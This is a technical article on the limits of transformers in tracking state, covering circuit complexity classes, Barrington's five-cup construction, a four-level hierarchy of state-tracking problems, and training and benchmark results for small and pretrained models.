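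$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, P_z / 10}{1/10} = \eta\, P_z .$$

If the observer knows that the ball starts at position 1, the belief starts as (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and always contains a single 1, at the ball's position, so updating the belief means following the ball. A method that computes exact beliefs for every hidden Markov model must be able to solve the shell game, so exact belief updating is at least as hard as this kind of state tracking.

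Adding up fading corrections worked well for Mess3 but fails here because the first swap matters as much as the last. If the observer doesn't know where the ball starts, the belief stays at one fifth for each position after any number of swaps.

### Three classes of circuits

Theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits to show that a fixed number of layers is not enough. A circuit is a loop-free network of logic gates. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth plays a similar role to the number of layers in a transformer.

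Each circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each input length $n$. In the three classes below, circuit size can grow no faster than a fixed power of $n$.

| Class | Depth | Gates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | constant | NOT, and AND and OR with any number of inputs | adding two binary numbers |
| TC0 | constant | the same, plus majority gates | deciding whether most bits are ones |
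| NC1 | proportional to $\log n$ | NOT, and AND and OR with two inputs | evaluating a logical formula |

*Transformers in DLOGTIME-Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) illustrates NC1 with the formula (0 AND NOT 1) OR (NOT 0 AND 1), which is true. Transformers can check whether the brackets in such a formula match. Finding the truth value of such formulas is NC1-complete, meaning that the problem is in NC1 and every other NC1 problem can be translated into it simply.

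AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, since no AC0 circuit family computes majority or parity. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that circuits of depth $d$ without majority gates need size at least $\exp(\Omega(n^{1/(d-1)}))$ to compute parity. With majority gates, a circuit can count the ones and check whether the count is odd.

TC0 lies inside NC1 because a circuit of logarithmic depth with two-input gates can replace each majority gate. Whether NC1 contains anything outside TC0 is an open question, and the limit on transformers depends on the answer.

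### Precision

The class a transformer belongs to depends on how many bits it uses for each number. With fixed precision, the number of bits, $p$, stays the same however long the input is. *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that a head can then give non-zero weight to at most $2^{2^p}$ positions, because smaller weights round to zero. On longer inputs, the head can't average over every position, so the construction for majority fails.

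Logarithmic precision allows the number of bits to grow in proportion to $\log n$. Numbering a million positions takes 20 bits, and numbering two million takes 21. Mixed precision lies between fixed and logarithmic precision because all numbers have a fixed number of bits except inside the sums that attention computes.

For fixed precision, the limit on state tracking does not depend on an unproven conjecture. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that fixed-precision transformers, with either softmax or average-hard attention, recognise only languages in AC0. In a shell game where the only moves are swapping positions 1 and 2 or swapping positions 3 and 4, object A starts at position 1 and is at position 2 exactly when the number of 1-2 swaps is odd. Tracking it therefore requires computing parity, which AC0 circuits cannot do.

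This proof is less relevant to real models than it looks. Merrill and Sabharwal calculate that the common 16-bit format bfloat16 allows uniform attention over up to $2^{134}$ tokens, and another 16-bit format over up to about 67 million. Only with 8-bit numbers is the limit, roughly 2,000 tokens, low enough to matter in practice. Real models can average over their whole input at the lengths people use. A model with logarithmic precision can do so at every length, so it is the more informative idealisation.

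### Turning a transformer into a circuit

A transformer with logarithmic precision and a fixed number of layers can compute only functions in TC0. The proof replaces every part of the network with a small circuit.

Most parts of the computation can be replaced by look-up tables. Suppose the input has 1,000 positions and each number has 10 bits. The product of two numbers depends on 20 bits, so a table with $2^{20}$ rows, about a million, lists every possible case. A circuit can implement this table at constant depth, with one AND gate for each row and OR gates to combine the results. A table for $c\log_2 n$ bits has $n^c$ rows, which is a power of $n$, as TC0 allows. The same method works for the exponential in the softmax, the division by the total, and the operations in the MLP.

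The sum over all positions depends on all $n$ numbers at once, so a table for it would be far too large, and the circuit needs majority gates instead. For simplicity, assume that the numbers are positive and in fixed-point form, which means they are whole multiples of some small unit. The circuit can write each number as a row of 1,023 bits with that many ones, so 5 becomes a row with exactly five ones. The sum of 1,000 numbers is then the number of ones among about a million bits. For each possible total $k$, a majority gate with some extra constant inputs checks whether there are at least $k$ ones. The largest $k$ that passes is the sum.

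Each transformer layer therefore becomes a circuit of constant depth $c$, with copies side by side for all positions and pairs of positions. Stacking $L$ layers gives depth $cL$, which does not grow with $n$ because $L$ is fixed.

Merrill and Sabharwal express the limit in logic by proving that, for any such transformer, a formula with the quantifiers "for all", "there exists" and "at least half of all positions" can describe the function it computes. It follows that a transformer's yes-or-no answer always equals one particular bit of the result of dividing one integer by another, where a much simpler procedure constructs both integers from the input. The proof also covers causal masking and next-token prediction, but not a decoder that adds its own output to the input and runs again.

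Could more precise numbers avoid the limit? Chiang shows that they don't, even if the number of bits grows as a power of $n$. Look-up tables would now be exponentially large, so this proof relies on actual arithmetic. Hesse and colleagues had shown in 2002 that TC0 circuits can multiply $n$ numbers together at once. To compute $e^x$, Chiang splits $x$ into a multiple of $\ln 2$ and a small remainder $r$. The first part gives a power of two, and the second a series,

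$$e^x = 2^k e^r , \qquad\qquad e^r \approx 1 + r + \frac{r^2}{2!} + \dots + \frac{r^{N-1}}{(N-1)!} .$$

A circuit can compute all the powers of $r$ in parallel and then add the terms. Adding floating-point numbers takes more care because they can differ enormously in size. Chiang groups numbers of similar size into blocks and proves that only the two largest blocks can affect the rounded result.

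For average-hard attention, Chiang needs no rounding if the weights are fractions and the model has no layer normalisation. The circuit stores every value as a pair of integers. Adding $n$ fractions over a common denominator can multiply the number of bits by about $n$, so after $L$ layers the values may need on the order of $n^L$ times as many bits as the position embeddings. This factor is still a power of $n$ when $L$ is constant.

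Chiang's results also apply to an exact softmax transformer if its output stays at least $2^{-q(n)}$ away from the decision threshold for some polynomial $q$. Margins that shrink as $1/n$, like those in the majority construction, easily meet this condition. The results could fail only for transformers with margins too small to meet it, and no computer could run those accurately with a reasonable number of bits.

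### Why five cups are enough

The other half of the argument is a theorem David Barrington proved in 1986. It implies that we can translate every problem in NC1 into a shell game with five cups, in which each move depends on only one bit of the original input.

The translation represents "true" by a move that shifts all five cups around a cycle, and "false" by no overall change. To see how it computes AND, take two such cycles. Move $\alpha$ sends the cup at position 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1. Move $\beta$ sends 1 to 3, 3 to 5, 5 to 4, 4 to 2 and 2 to 1. For two input bits $x$ and $y$, the game is:

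1. If $x$ is 1, do $\alpha$.
2. If $y$ is 1, do $\beta$.
3. If $x$ is 1, undo $\alpha$.
4. If $y$ is 1, undo $\beta$.

| $x$ | $y$ | Moves | Final position of the ball that starts at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | $\alpha$, then $\alpha^{-1}$ | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | $\beta$, then $\beta^{-1}$ | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | $\alpha$, $\beta$, $\alpha^{-1}$, $\beta^{-1}$ | 3 |

If either bit is 0, the remaining moves cancel. If both bits are 1, the moves don't cancel, because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ give different results in different orders. In that case the ball goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, then to 5 and finally to 3.

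The four moves together send 1 to 3, 3 to 2, 2 to 5, 5 to 4 and 4 to 1, which is again a cycle of all five cups, so the whole game can replace a single bit in a larger game. Relabelling the cups turns any five-cup cycle into any other, so the smaller game can always be set up to produce the cycle that the larger game requires. For NOT, the game ends with one extra move that undoes the cycle for "true", so a true input gives no overall change and a false one gives a cycle. Combining AND and NOT gives OR.

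Each AND uses the game for each of its two inputs twice, so a circuit of depth $D$ becomes a game of at most about $4^D$ moves. If $D = c\log_2 n$, this bound is $n^{2c}$, a power of $n$. Writing each cycle as four swaps makes the game four times as long. Following one ball is enough to determine the answer, so the hidden Markov model with only five states is already this hard.

The construction fails with four cups or fewer. Nesting the pattern "$\alpha$, $\beta$, undo $\alpha$, undo $\beta$" three times always returns the cups to where they started, whatever the moves are, so their final positions carry no information about deeper parts of the circuit. Groups in which some fixed depth of nesting always cancels out like this are called solvable, and their word problems are in TC0.

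The five-cup word problem is itself in NC1. A circuit combines neighbouring moves in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on for $\log_2 n$ rounds. There are only 120 rearrangements, so each combination takes a circuit of fixed size. This makes the problem NC1-complete, so a TC0 circuit family for it would give TC0 circuits for every problem in NC1.

### The unproved condition

So if TC0 differs from NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision solves the five-cup word problem at all lengths. If the classes are equal, some transformers whose width can grow as a power of $n$ could solve it. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a proof that such transformers, with logarithmic precision, can compute everything in TC0.

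Nobody has proved that TC0 and NC1 differ. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) says the separation is widely believed and lists composition in non-solvable groups, such as $S_5$, among the problems that might be used to prove it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (November 2026) still assumes that they differ when it states its limits on transformers.

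Existing techniques are a long way from proving that TC0 differs from NC1. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it is unknown whether TC0 differs even from the class of all problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which contains NC1. TC0 circuits are built from threshold gates, which compare a weighted sum of their inputs with a fixed number. Even for circuits with just two levels of these gates, the best results for a decade ruled out only circuits with fewer than about $n^2$ gates. Chen, Tal and Wang improved on this in March 2026 in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*. Separating TC0 from NC1 requires ruling out circuits whose size is any power of $n$, at every constant depth.

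AI systems have since solved many open problems in complexity theory, but apparently not whether TC0 equals NC1. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an index of results that OpenAI released in October, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, including a new bound for circuits of depth three. None of the titles concerns TC0 and NC1. In November, Anthropic proved VP ≠ VNP, which concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers or variables instead of operating on bits. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains that the proof provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes.

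The widespread belief that TC0 is separate from NC1 probably deserves less confidence than it did a year ago. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the number of operations grows with the size of the matrices, was exactly 2. OpenAI has now proved that it is 9/4. The separation of TC0 from NC1 remains plausible because decades of work have produced no constant-depth method for tracking five cups, but that doesn't prove that no such method exists.

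The argument does not depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which was refuted together with SETH in October 2026. As Computational Complexity explains, the hypothesis concerned the running time of algorithms for 3-SAT. Neither the simulation of transformers by circuits nor Barrington's theorem uses it.

### Do finite inputs make the theorem irrelevant?

Every real model has a maximum input length, and the theorem only rules out success at all lengths. It doesn't give a length at which a model with 36 layers must fail. In this respect it is weaker than the communication bounds for a single layer, which give actual numbers of tokens. The theorem also concerns the worst case, so a model might still be right on almost every input.

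The second complaint has a good answer for groups such as $S_5$. Suppose each token can be any of the 120 rearrangements, and a model is right on 60% of random sequences. To solve one particular sequence $g_1, \dots, g_n$, draw random rearrangements $h_0, \dots, h_n$ and replace each $g_i$ with

$$g_i' = h_{i-1}^{-1}\, g_i\, h_i .$$

In the product of the new sequence, every $h$ except the first and last cancels with its own inverse, which leaves $h_0^{-1}(g_1 \cdots g_n)\,h_n$. Undoing $h_0$ and $h_n$ gives the original product. The new sequence is completely random whatever the original was, so the model is right with probability 60%. Repeating this with many random choices of the $h$ values and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely. All the extra steps are possible in constant depth. So a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't maintain 60% accuracy on random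 sequences at every length if TC0 differs from NC1 even when each input length may have its own unrelated circuit.

The objection about finite length is stronger, because the required depth may grow very slowly. A transformer can combine neighbouring updates in pairs, as the NC1 circuit and Hu, Liu and Jin's construction do, instead of applying one update per layer. The table shows the number of layers each method needs, omitting a small constant.

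| Updates | One update per layer | Joining pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 | 5 |
| 1,024 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 131,072 | 131,072 | 17 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 20 |

The maximum input of gpt-oss-120b is 131,072 tokens, which requires 17 rounds of joining. The first seven rounds reach back fewer than 128 tokens, so the first seven layers can do them, even those with a limited window. The other ten rounds need full attention, which only every second layer has, so they take up to 20 more layers. That makes at most 27 layers, so the model's 36 are enough in principle for a shell game that fills its context.

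Width can replace some of this depth. If each layer joins three partial results, the computation needs only $\log_3 n$ rounds, or 11 for 131,072 updates. An MLP that stored every combination separately would then have to distinguish $120^3$ cases, about 1.7 million, compared with 14,400 for pairs. If TC0 differs from NC1, the number of layers must grow without bound as $n$ increases, but it is unknown whether it must grow as fast as $\log n$.

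The theorem therefore does not explain well why a deep model makes mistakes after a few dozen swaps. It matters in practice for generalisation to longer inputs. A short program with a loop can follow the cups through any number of swaps, whereas a transformer with $L$ layers that combines updates in pairs can track at most about $2^L$ of them.

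## Which kinds of state can attention track?

The five-cup game belongs to the hardest class of finite state tracking, but many updates in programs and stories are simpler. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* sorts state-tracking problems into four levels, each corresponding to a kind of line in a computer program.

| Level | Typical code | Effect of an update | Algebraic name |
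|---|---|---|---|
| Write-once | `let x = 4` | sets a variable that never changes again | R-trivial |
| Overwriting | `x = 4`, later `x = 2` | replaces the old value with a constant | aperiodic |
| Self-reference | `x = x + 5` | computes the new value from the old one | soluble |
| Swaps | `x, y = y, x` | moves values between variables | general finite |

Each level includes the ones above it. Variables have finitely many possible values, so `x = x + 5` wraps around like the hours on a clock. To find the value of a write-once variable, a model only has to locate its assignment. If the variable can be overwritten, the model has to locate the latest assignment. With self-reference, the value also depends on every increment since the last overwrite, and with swaps it depends on the order of the updates too.

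### Building a system from simple parts

The levels come from a theorem that Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes published in 1965. It states that a cascade of simple machines can reproduce any system with finitely many states. In a cascade, each machine receives the current input together with the states of the machines before it. Four kinds of machine are enough:

- a flag, which an update can set but never clear
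- a memory cell, which keeps the last value written to it
- a counter, which adds numbers modulo a prime $p$
- a machine for a non-commutative simple group, which does not break down into smaller groups. The smallest such group contains the 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce.

Write-once problems need only flags, and overwriting problems need only memory cells. Soluble (solvable) problems need memory cells and counters. Only problems at the level with swaps need non-commutative simple groups.

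*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that behaves like a toy car on a circular track. Suppose the track has five stations, numbered 0 to 4, and the car starts at station 0. One token moves the car forward one station, and another turns it around. Order matters, because turning and then driving takes the car to station 4, while driving and then turning leaves it at station 1.

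Two counters can track the car. The first counts the turns modulo 2, which gives the car's direction at every step. The second adds 1 or −1 modulo 5 for each forward move, depending on that direction. For the sequence forward, forward, turn, forward, turn, forward, forward, the second counter adds $1 + 1 - 1 + 1 + 1 = 3$, so the car ends at station 3. Attention can compute this sum in one step once the first counter has supplied the directions.

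The four-cup shell game breaks down in the same way into three counters modulo 2 and one modulo 3. Together, the counters have $2 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 = 24$ states, one for each arrangement of the cups. The five-cup game does not break down into counters.

### What each kind of attention can track

Which levels a transformer can handle at every input length depends on its type of attention and its precision.

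| Attention | Precision | State tracking at every length |
|---|---|---|
| softmax | fixed | write-once problems, or more under some rounding rules |
| softmax | mixed | part of the overwriting level |
| average-hard | logarithmic | exactly the soluble level, if TC0 differs from NC1 |
| softmax | logarithmic | at most the soluble level, if TC0 differs from NC1 |

The exception at fixed precision arises because the result of rounded addition depends on the order in which the terms are added. *Encoder–Decoder Transformers* (Ahvonen, Heiman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a tiny number format that cannot represent 9 and rounds it to 8. In this format, $(1 + 4) + 5$ is 10, but $1 + (4 + 5)$ is 8.

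*A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) treats an attention head as a machine that reads from left to right and keeps a running numerator and denominator for each possible query. At fixed precision these numbers can take only finitely many values, so the head has finitely many states. With a modified version of softmax, the head's state is write-once, like a checklist whose items can be ticked but never unticked.

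Nowak and colleagues prove that rounding in ordinary floating-point softmax also lets a head overwrite earlier information. Once the denominator is large, adding a small weight may not change it, because the sum rounds back to the same number. The numerator can be much smaller, since positive and negative values cancel, so the same token can still change it. Nowak and colleagues also prove that no number of layers or heads lets such a model compute parity or count modulo any number. Their results cover transformers without positional encoding.

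At mixed precision, softmax transformers can track some state beyond write-once variables but not everything on the overwriting level. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* proves that stacking layers can reproduce a cascade, and a cascade of memory cells covers the whole overwriting level. If a mixed-precision softmax transformer could run one memory cell at every length, it could therefore handle the whole level. Since these transformers cannot handle the whole level, they cannot reliably track even a single variable that later tokens may overwrite. A likely reason is that older writes dilute the latest one.

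Average-hard attention with logarithmic precision can simulate a memory cell in one layer. The head gives writes a higher score than all other tokens and adds a small bonus that grows with position, so the latest write has the highest score.

A counter modulo $p$ takes eight layers. Suppose $p = 3$ and the numbers to add are 1, 2, 2, 1, 2. Heads with uniform attention count two 1s and three 2s. Further layers reduce these counts modulo 3, to 2 and 0, and an MLP computes $1 \times 2 + 2 \times 0 = 2$. This matches the actual sum, 8, which is 2 modulo 3.

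With memory cells and counters, such a transformer can solve every soluble problem. If TC0 differs from NC1, the TC0 limit rules out all the others. The same limit holds for softmax at logarithmic precision, but nobody knows whether softmax can reach it. The known method for imitating hard attention with softmax doesn't give a single set of weights that works for all input lengths.

### An eight-step product in three layers

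Liu and colleagues show how a transformer can combine updates in pairs for any finite system, including the five-cup game. This takes $\lceil \log_2 T \rceil$ layers for $T$ updates. Each position stores a rule for how a stretch of updates rearranges the cups, instead of storing the current row. In layer $\ell$, one head reads the rule at its own position and another reads the rule $2^{\ell-1}$ positions back. The MLP then combines the two rules into one.

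This example uses eight swaps, of positions 1-2, 2-5, 1-3, 3-4, 1-2, 4-5, 2-3 and 1-5. Each rule in the table appears as the row it would produce from ABCDE, with the swaps it covers in brackets.

| | Position 2 | Position 4 | Position 6 | Position 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | AECDB (2) | ABDCE (4) | ABCED (6) | EBCDA (8) |
| After layer 1 | BECDA (1–2) | CBDAE (3–4) | BACED (5–6) | ECBDA (7–8) |
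| After layer 2 | BECDA (1–2) | CEDBA (1–4) | BCDEA (3–6) | DCAEB (5–8) |
| After layer 3 | BECDA (1–2) | CEDBA (1–4) | ECDAB (1–6) | BDCAE (1–8) |

In layer 3, position 8 reads the rule CEDBA from position 4 and applies its own rule, DCAEB, to it. The D at the start of DCAEB means the first place receives the letter in the fourth place, which is B in CEDBA. Filling in the other places the same way gives BDCAE, the same row we get by carrying out the eight swaps one at a time. Position 6 reads from position 2 in the same layer, so every position gets the correct result for its own prefix.

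Liu and colleagues store a rule as a list with one destination per state, so the MLP doesn't need a separate entry for each of the $120 \times 120$ pairs of rearrangements. Its width grows only with the square of the number of states. Their construction finds the right earlier position by placing all positions on a circle and rotating the keys by a fixed angle. With longer inputs, the positions sit closer together on the circle, so the weights have to grow with $T$ and each maximum length needs its own transformer.

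### Shortcuts with a constant number of layers

For solvable systems, Liu and colleagues prove that the number of layers need not grow with sequence length. They build the Krohn–Rhodes cascade from attention layers, with one layer for each memory cell or counter. Each counter layer adds up its inputs with uniform attention, and its MLP looks up the remainder.

The drawback is that the MLP gets wider as the input gets longer, because it has to store the remainder of every possible total. The general bound on its width is also doubly exponential in the number of states. The hard-attention construction described above avoids the growth with length but uses more layers. It needs 32 layers for the four counters of the four-cup game, and combining updates in pairs would handle about four billion updates with 32 layers. A constant-depth method may therefore save no layers at any realistic length.

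Some systems have shortcuts that need far fewer layers. Suppose someone walks along a line with a wall at each end, and a step into a wall has no effect. Liu and colleagues show that two layers are enough to track the walker's position, however long the line. The first layer adds up the steps as if there were no walls. The second finds the last time the walker stood at a wall, after which a plain sum gives the right answer. In a trained four-layer model, Liu and colleagues found first-layer heads that attended uniformly and last-layer heads that attended to the moments when the walker was at a wall, consistent with this solution.

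### Which shortcuts training found

Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2-like models with 1 to 16 layers on 19 systems. Each sequence had 100 updates, and the training data gave the correct state after every update. Given enough layers, the best of 20 runs for each system exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same length. The table gives the best accuracy for six of the systems, averaged over all positions in the sequence.

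| System | Level | 3 layers | 7 layers | 10 layers | 13 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk between walls, nine places | overwriting | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity | self-reference | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Four cups, even rearrangements | self-reference | 49.1% | 90.9% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| Four cups, all rearrangements | self-reference | 22.0% | 50.8% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| Five cups, even rearrangements | swaps | 32.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
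| Five cups, all rearrangements | swaps | 14.6% | 32.8% | 94.8% | 99.3% |

Combining updates in pairs takes seven layers for 100 updates. Trained models matched this depth on the even rearrangements of five cups but needed about 13 layers when all rearrangements were allowed. The number of layers needed did not visibly depend on whether the system was soluble. The full four-cup game needed about as many layers as the full five-cup game, and with only even rearrangements, five cups needed fewer layers than four. Liu and colleagues warn that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because each correct state in a larger system gives the model more information during training.

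Training was also unstable. With four layers, the best run on parity reached 100%, but the median run reached only 81%.

The learned shortcuts broke down on unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues trained models to compute parity on 40-bit strings in which half the bits were ones on average. Accuracy fell sharply when they changed the proportion of ones, even though the strings did not get longer. The models made mistakes most often on strings whose number of ones was rare in the training data. We would expect this from a model that counts the ones and has memorised which counts are odd.

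The errors were worse for unusually low counts than for unusually high ones. In training, low counts mostly occur near the start of a string, so the models may have learned to associate low counts with early positions. Shifting the position numbers at random during training greatly improved performance on low counts.

Accuracy also dropped sharply on strings longer than 40 bits. Random shifts helped again but did not solve the problem. A recurrent LSTM made no errors in any of these tests. It also learned the five-cup game when the training data included only a few of the intermediate states, which transformers could not do.

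*On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) reports that transformers need much more data than recurrent networks as the number of states and the sequence length increase. A recurrent network uses the same weights for every length, so training on one length improves its performance on others. Transformers shared almost nothing between lengths, and training on one length sometimes made performance on another worse. Their failures on longer sequences therefore seem to come from learning a separate solution for each length, as well as from unfamiliar position numbers.

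### Parity and sensitivity

Parity, the self-referential update `x = x + 1` modulo 2, shows how much expressivity and learnability can differ. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) construct a four-layer softmax transformer that computes parity at every length and works with a causal mask. Earlier constructions needed features that models in use lack, such as hard attention, normalisation with $\varepsilon = 0$, or position vectors that depend on the total length. The new construction's position vectors can grow with the position, so Hahn's dilution argument doesn't apply.

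Kozachinskiy and colleagues also prove that no one-layer transformer of fixed size can compute parity. The proof uses average sensitivity. For a yes-or-no function $f$ of $n$ bits, let $s_x(f)$ be the number of bits in the string $x$ that would change the answer if we flipped them one at a time. The average sensitivity is the mean over all strings:

$$\mathrm{as}_n(f) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{x} s_x(f) .$$

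For three bits, parity has an average sensitivity of 3, because flipping any bit changes the answer. Majority has an average sensitivity of 1.5, because no single flip changes the answer for 000 or 111, and flipping either of two bits changes it for each of the other six strings. For $n$ bits, parity's average sensitivity is $n$, the maximum, while majority's is only about $\sqrt{n}$.

In a one-layer transformer, each position other than the last adds one of two fixed amounts, depending on its bit, to the numerator and denominator of a head's weighted average. These sums are therefore linear functions of the bits. The rest of the network applies the same rule to a fixed number of these functions at every input length. Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove that the average sensitivity of the result is at most $\sqrt{n}$ times a power of $\log n$, which is too low for parity. Liu and colleagues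 construct a one-layer transformer for parity, but its MLP gets wider as the input gets longer.

A four-layer solution exists, yet training rarely finds a solution that works at all lengths. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this through the effect of small changes to the weights. Let $T_\theta$ be a transformer with weights $\theta$ that outputs 1 or −1. They nudge all the weights by a random vector $\Delta$ of length $\rho$ and measure the average squared change in the output:

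$$L_{\rho,n} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{\lVert \Delta \rVert = \rho}\, \big( T_{\theta + \Delta}(x) - T_{\theta}(x) \big)^2 .$$

For a transformer with $L$ layers and width $d > 12L$, they prove that

$$\lim_{\rho \to 0}\, \liminf_{n \to \infty}\, L_{\rho,n} \;\ge\; \liminf_{n \to \infty} \frac{\mathrm{as}_n(T_\theta)}{n} \;-\; L\,e^{-\Omega(d)} .$$

The last term is small in a wide model. For parity, the fraction is always 1, so if the input is long enough, even a tiny nudge changes the output by about 1 on average, as much as the difference between a correct answer (1 or −1) and an uninformative 0. For majority, the fraction approaches zero, so the theorem does not predict this fragility.

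Layer normalisation has to offset dilution by magnifying the effect of one bit enough to flip the answer. A small change to the weights can greatly reduce this magnification. Training would have to find the right weights exactly, since any deviation causes failures on long enough inputs.

Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on four functions with inputs of 4 to 30 bits. For parity, the models' sensitivity to small changes in their weights rose steadily with input length. It stayed far lower for the other three functions, which were majority, the first bit and the average of the bits. In the runs that learned parity on 25 bits, this sensitivity jumped when the loss dropped to zero.

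The theorem applies to encoders without a causal mask on very long inputs. It describes the region around a solution, not the path training takes. It also requires layer normalisation, so it doesn't cover the four-layer construction by Kozachinskiy and colleagues.

At moderate lengths, the training signal also matters. Liu and colleagues' models learned parity on 100 bits, while those of Altabaa and colleagues failed even on their training data. Training on the correct state at every position probably helped Liu and colleagues' models, because it lets a model learn short prefixes first.

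The four levels also differ in sensitivity. The number of updates that can affect the answer grows more slowly than the sequence length in write-once and overwriting problems, but in proportion to it in problems that need counters or swaps. Hahn and Rofin's explanation therefore predicts a jump in difficulty from overwriting to self-reference.

### How StateBench tests the four levels

StateBench, the benchmark in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models*, has problems with 2 to 16 variables and up to 64,000 assignments. The researchers first generate a problem that mixes swaps with assignments of new constants, then rewrite it for each of the other levels.

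- For self-reference, they replace each assignment from another variable with an increment that gives the same value.
- For overwriting, they write that value directly.
- For write-once, they replace every assignment with the variable's initial value.

All four versions therefore have the same number of variables and assign values to them at the same places. The write-once version is very easy, since any assignment to a variable reveals its final value. Each problem has one correct final state and four wrong ones, so random guessing gives 20% accuracy in the multiple-choice version.

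The median share of steps at which changing a variable could affect the final result was 0.08 for the write-once and overwriting problems, 0.76 for self-reference and 0.75 for swaps. In CruxEval, a set of short Python functions for testing code understanding, many functions had very low shares and many had very high ones, which suggests that the harder levels occur in real code.

### Small models trained on the task

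The researchers trained models with 275 million parameters on problems with 8 to 256 assignments, then tested them on problems with up to 64,000. They compared transformers with Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design whose state is a matrix, and with hybrids of the two.

Transformers learned the write-once and overwriting problems well at the training lengths. Models without positional encoding got worse as soon as the test exceeded 256 assignments, while models with rotary encoding got worse only beyond roughly ten times the training length. The transformers failed to generalise on self-reference, and on swaps they did not fully learn even the training lengths.

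Gated DeltaNet perfectly solved all problems without swaps, up to 64,000 assignments. It also learned to handle swaps at the training lengths. On longer problems with swaps, a version whose updates can reverse the sign of part of the state kept working up to about ten times the training length, while a version without this ability got worse immediately. The hybrids performed much like their recurrent parts.

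The ranking of the levels largely matches the theory, but the trained transformers fell short of their theoretical limits. None of them solved write-once problems at every length, though a fixed-precision softmax transformer can.

Swap problems were harder when more steps could affect the answer, even for models that had learned the task. Sorting the training problems from least to most sensitive made almost no difference, apart from a weak improvement for transformers with rotary encoding.

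### Pretrained and frontier models

The same researchers tested models trained on ordinary text and code, including the 7-billion-parameter transformer Olmo 3 and its hybrid counterpart of the same size. They wrote each problem in six ways, for example as code, spreadsheet instructions or people moving between rooms, and reported each model's best result across the six.

Even with this generous scoring, every pretrained model scored at chance on swaps at all lengths. On overwriting problems, the 7-billion-parameter models reached only about 90% accuracy, and they did worse beyond the 8,000-token length used in most of their training. All models did well on write-once problems except a 275-million-parameter transformer, which dropped to chance beyond 8,000 tokens.

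Small models almost always solved write-once problems phrased as "special magic numbers" hidden in an essay, but they were close to chance when the same problems were phrased as spreadsheet instructions. Some failures therefore come from misunderstanding the format rather than from an inability to track the state.

Four commercial models released in September 2026 (Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) had to write out the final state instead of choosing from five options. All four did well on write-once and overwriting problems. On self-reference and swaps, their accuracy declined with length and fell to chance, which is close to zero in this format, at lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

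*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* does not report how much reasoning these four models could write before answering or whether they could run code, so the result is hard to interpret. A model that can run code could solve any of these problems with a short program, and a model that writes down each intermediate state isn't limited to one pass through its layers. If the models could do neither, the test measured what their layers can track in a single pass. If they could reason at length, it measured how reliably they can carry out thousands of simple steps in writing.

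The limit on constant-depth transformers doesn't explain the failures well in either case. It rules out only swaps, and the models' accuracy also fell to chance on self-reference.

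## What mechanisms do trained language models use to track state?

Researchers mostly use two methods to find out how a trained model tracks state. The first is to train a probe, a small and usually linear classifier that predicts a quantity, such as the current state, from the model's internal vectors. The second is activation patching, in which they run the model on two inputs, copy some internal vectors from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes.

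Pretrained language models track state differently from small models trained on a single task. The small models usually get the correct state as a training target after every update, while pretrained models learn from ordinary text and code and have to answer questions about a story or program without such training.

### Four ways to follow the cups

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained models on shell games with three and five cups. Each token was one rearrangement of the cups, not necessarily a swap, and the model had to give the resulting order after every token. The dataset had a million sequences of 100 rearrangements, with 90% used for training. Most experiments started from Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter model already trained on ordinary text. Others used GPT-2 models, models of other sizes, or random starting weights.

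Li and colleagues considered four algorithms that the models might learn:

- The sequential algorithm applies one update per layer.
- The parallel algorithm finds the state in a constant number of layers, which is possible with three cups.
- The associative algorithm joins neighbouring stretches of updates in pairs.
- The parity-associative algorithm first works out whether the overall rearrangement takes an odd or an even number of swaps, then finds the rest of the answer by joining stretches.

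To tell them apart, the researchers changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, which changes the final state. They ran the model on the altered sequence but restored the original vectors at the first few positions after a given layer. The table shows how many positions they would have to restore to recover the original answer in a game of eight updates. It assumes that the parallel algorithm finishes in layer 2 and parity takes one layer.

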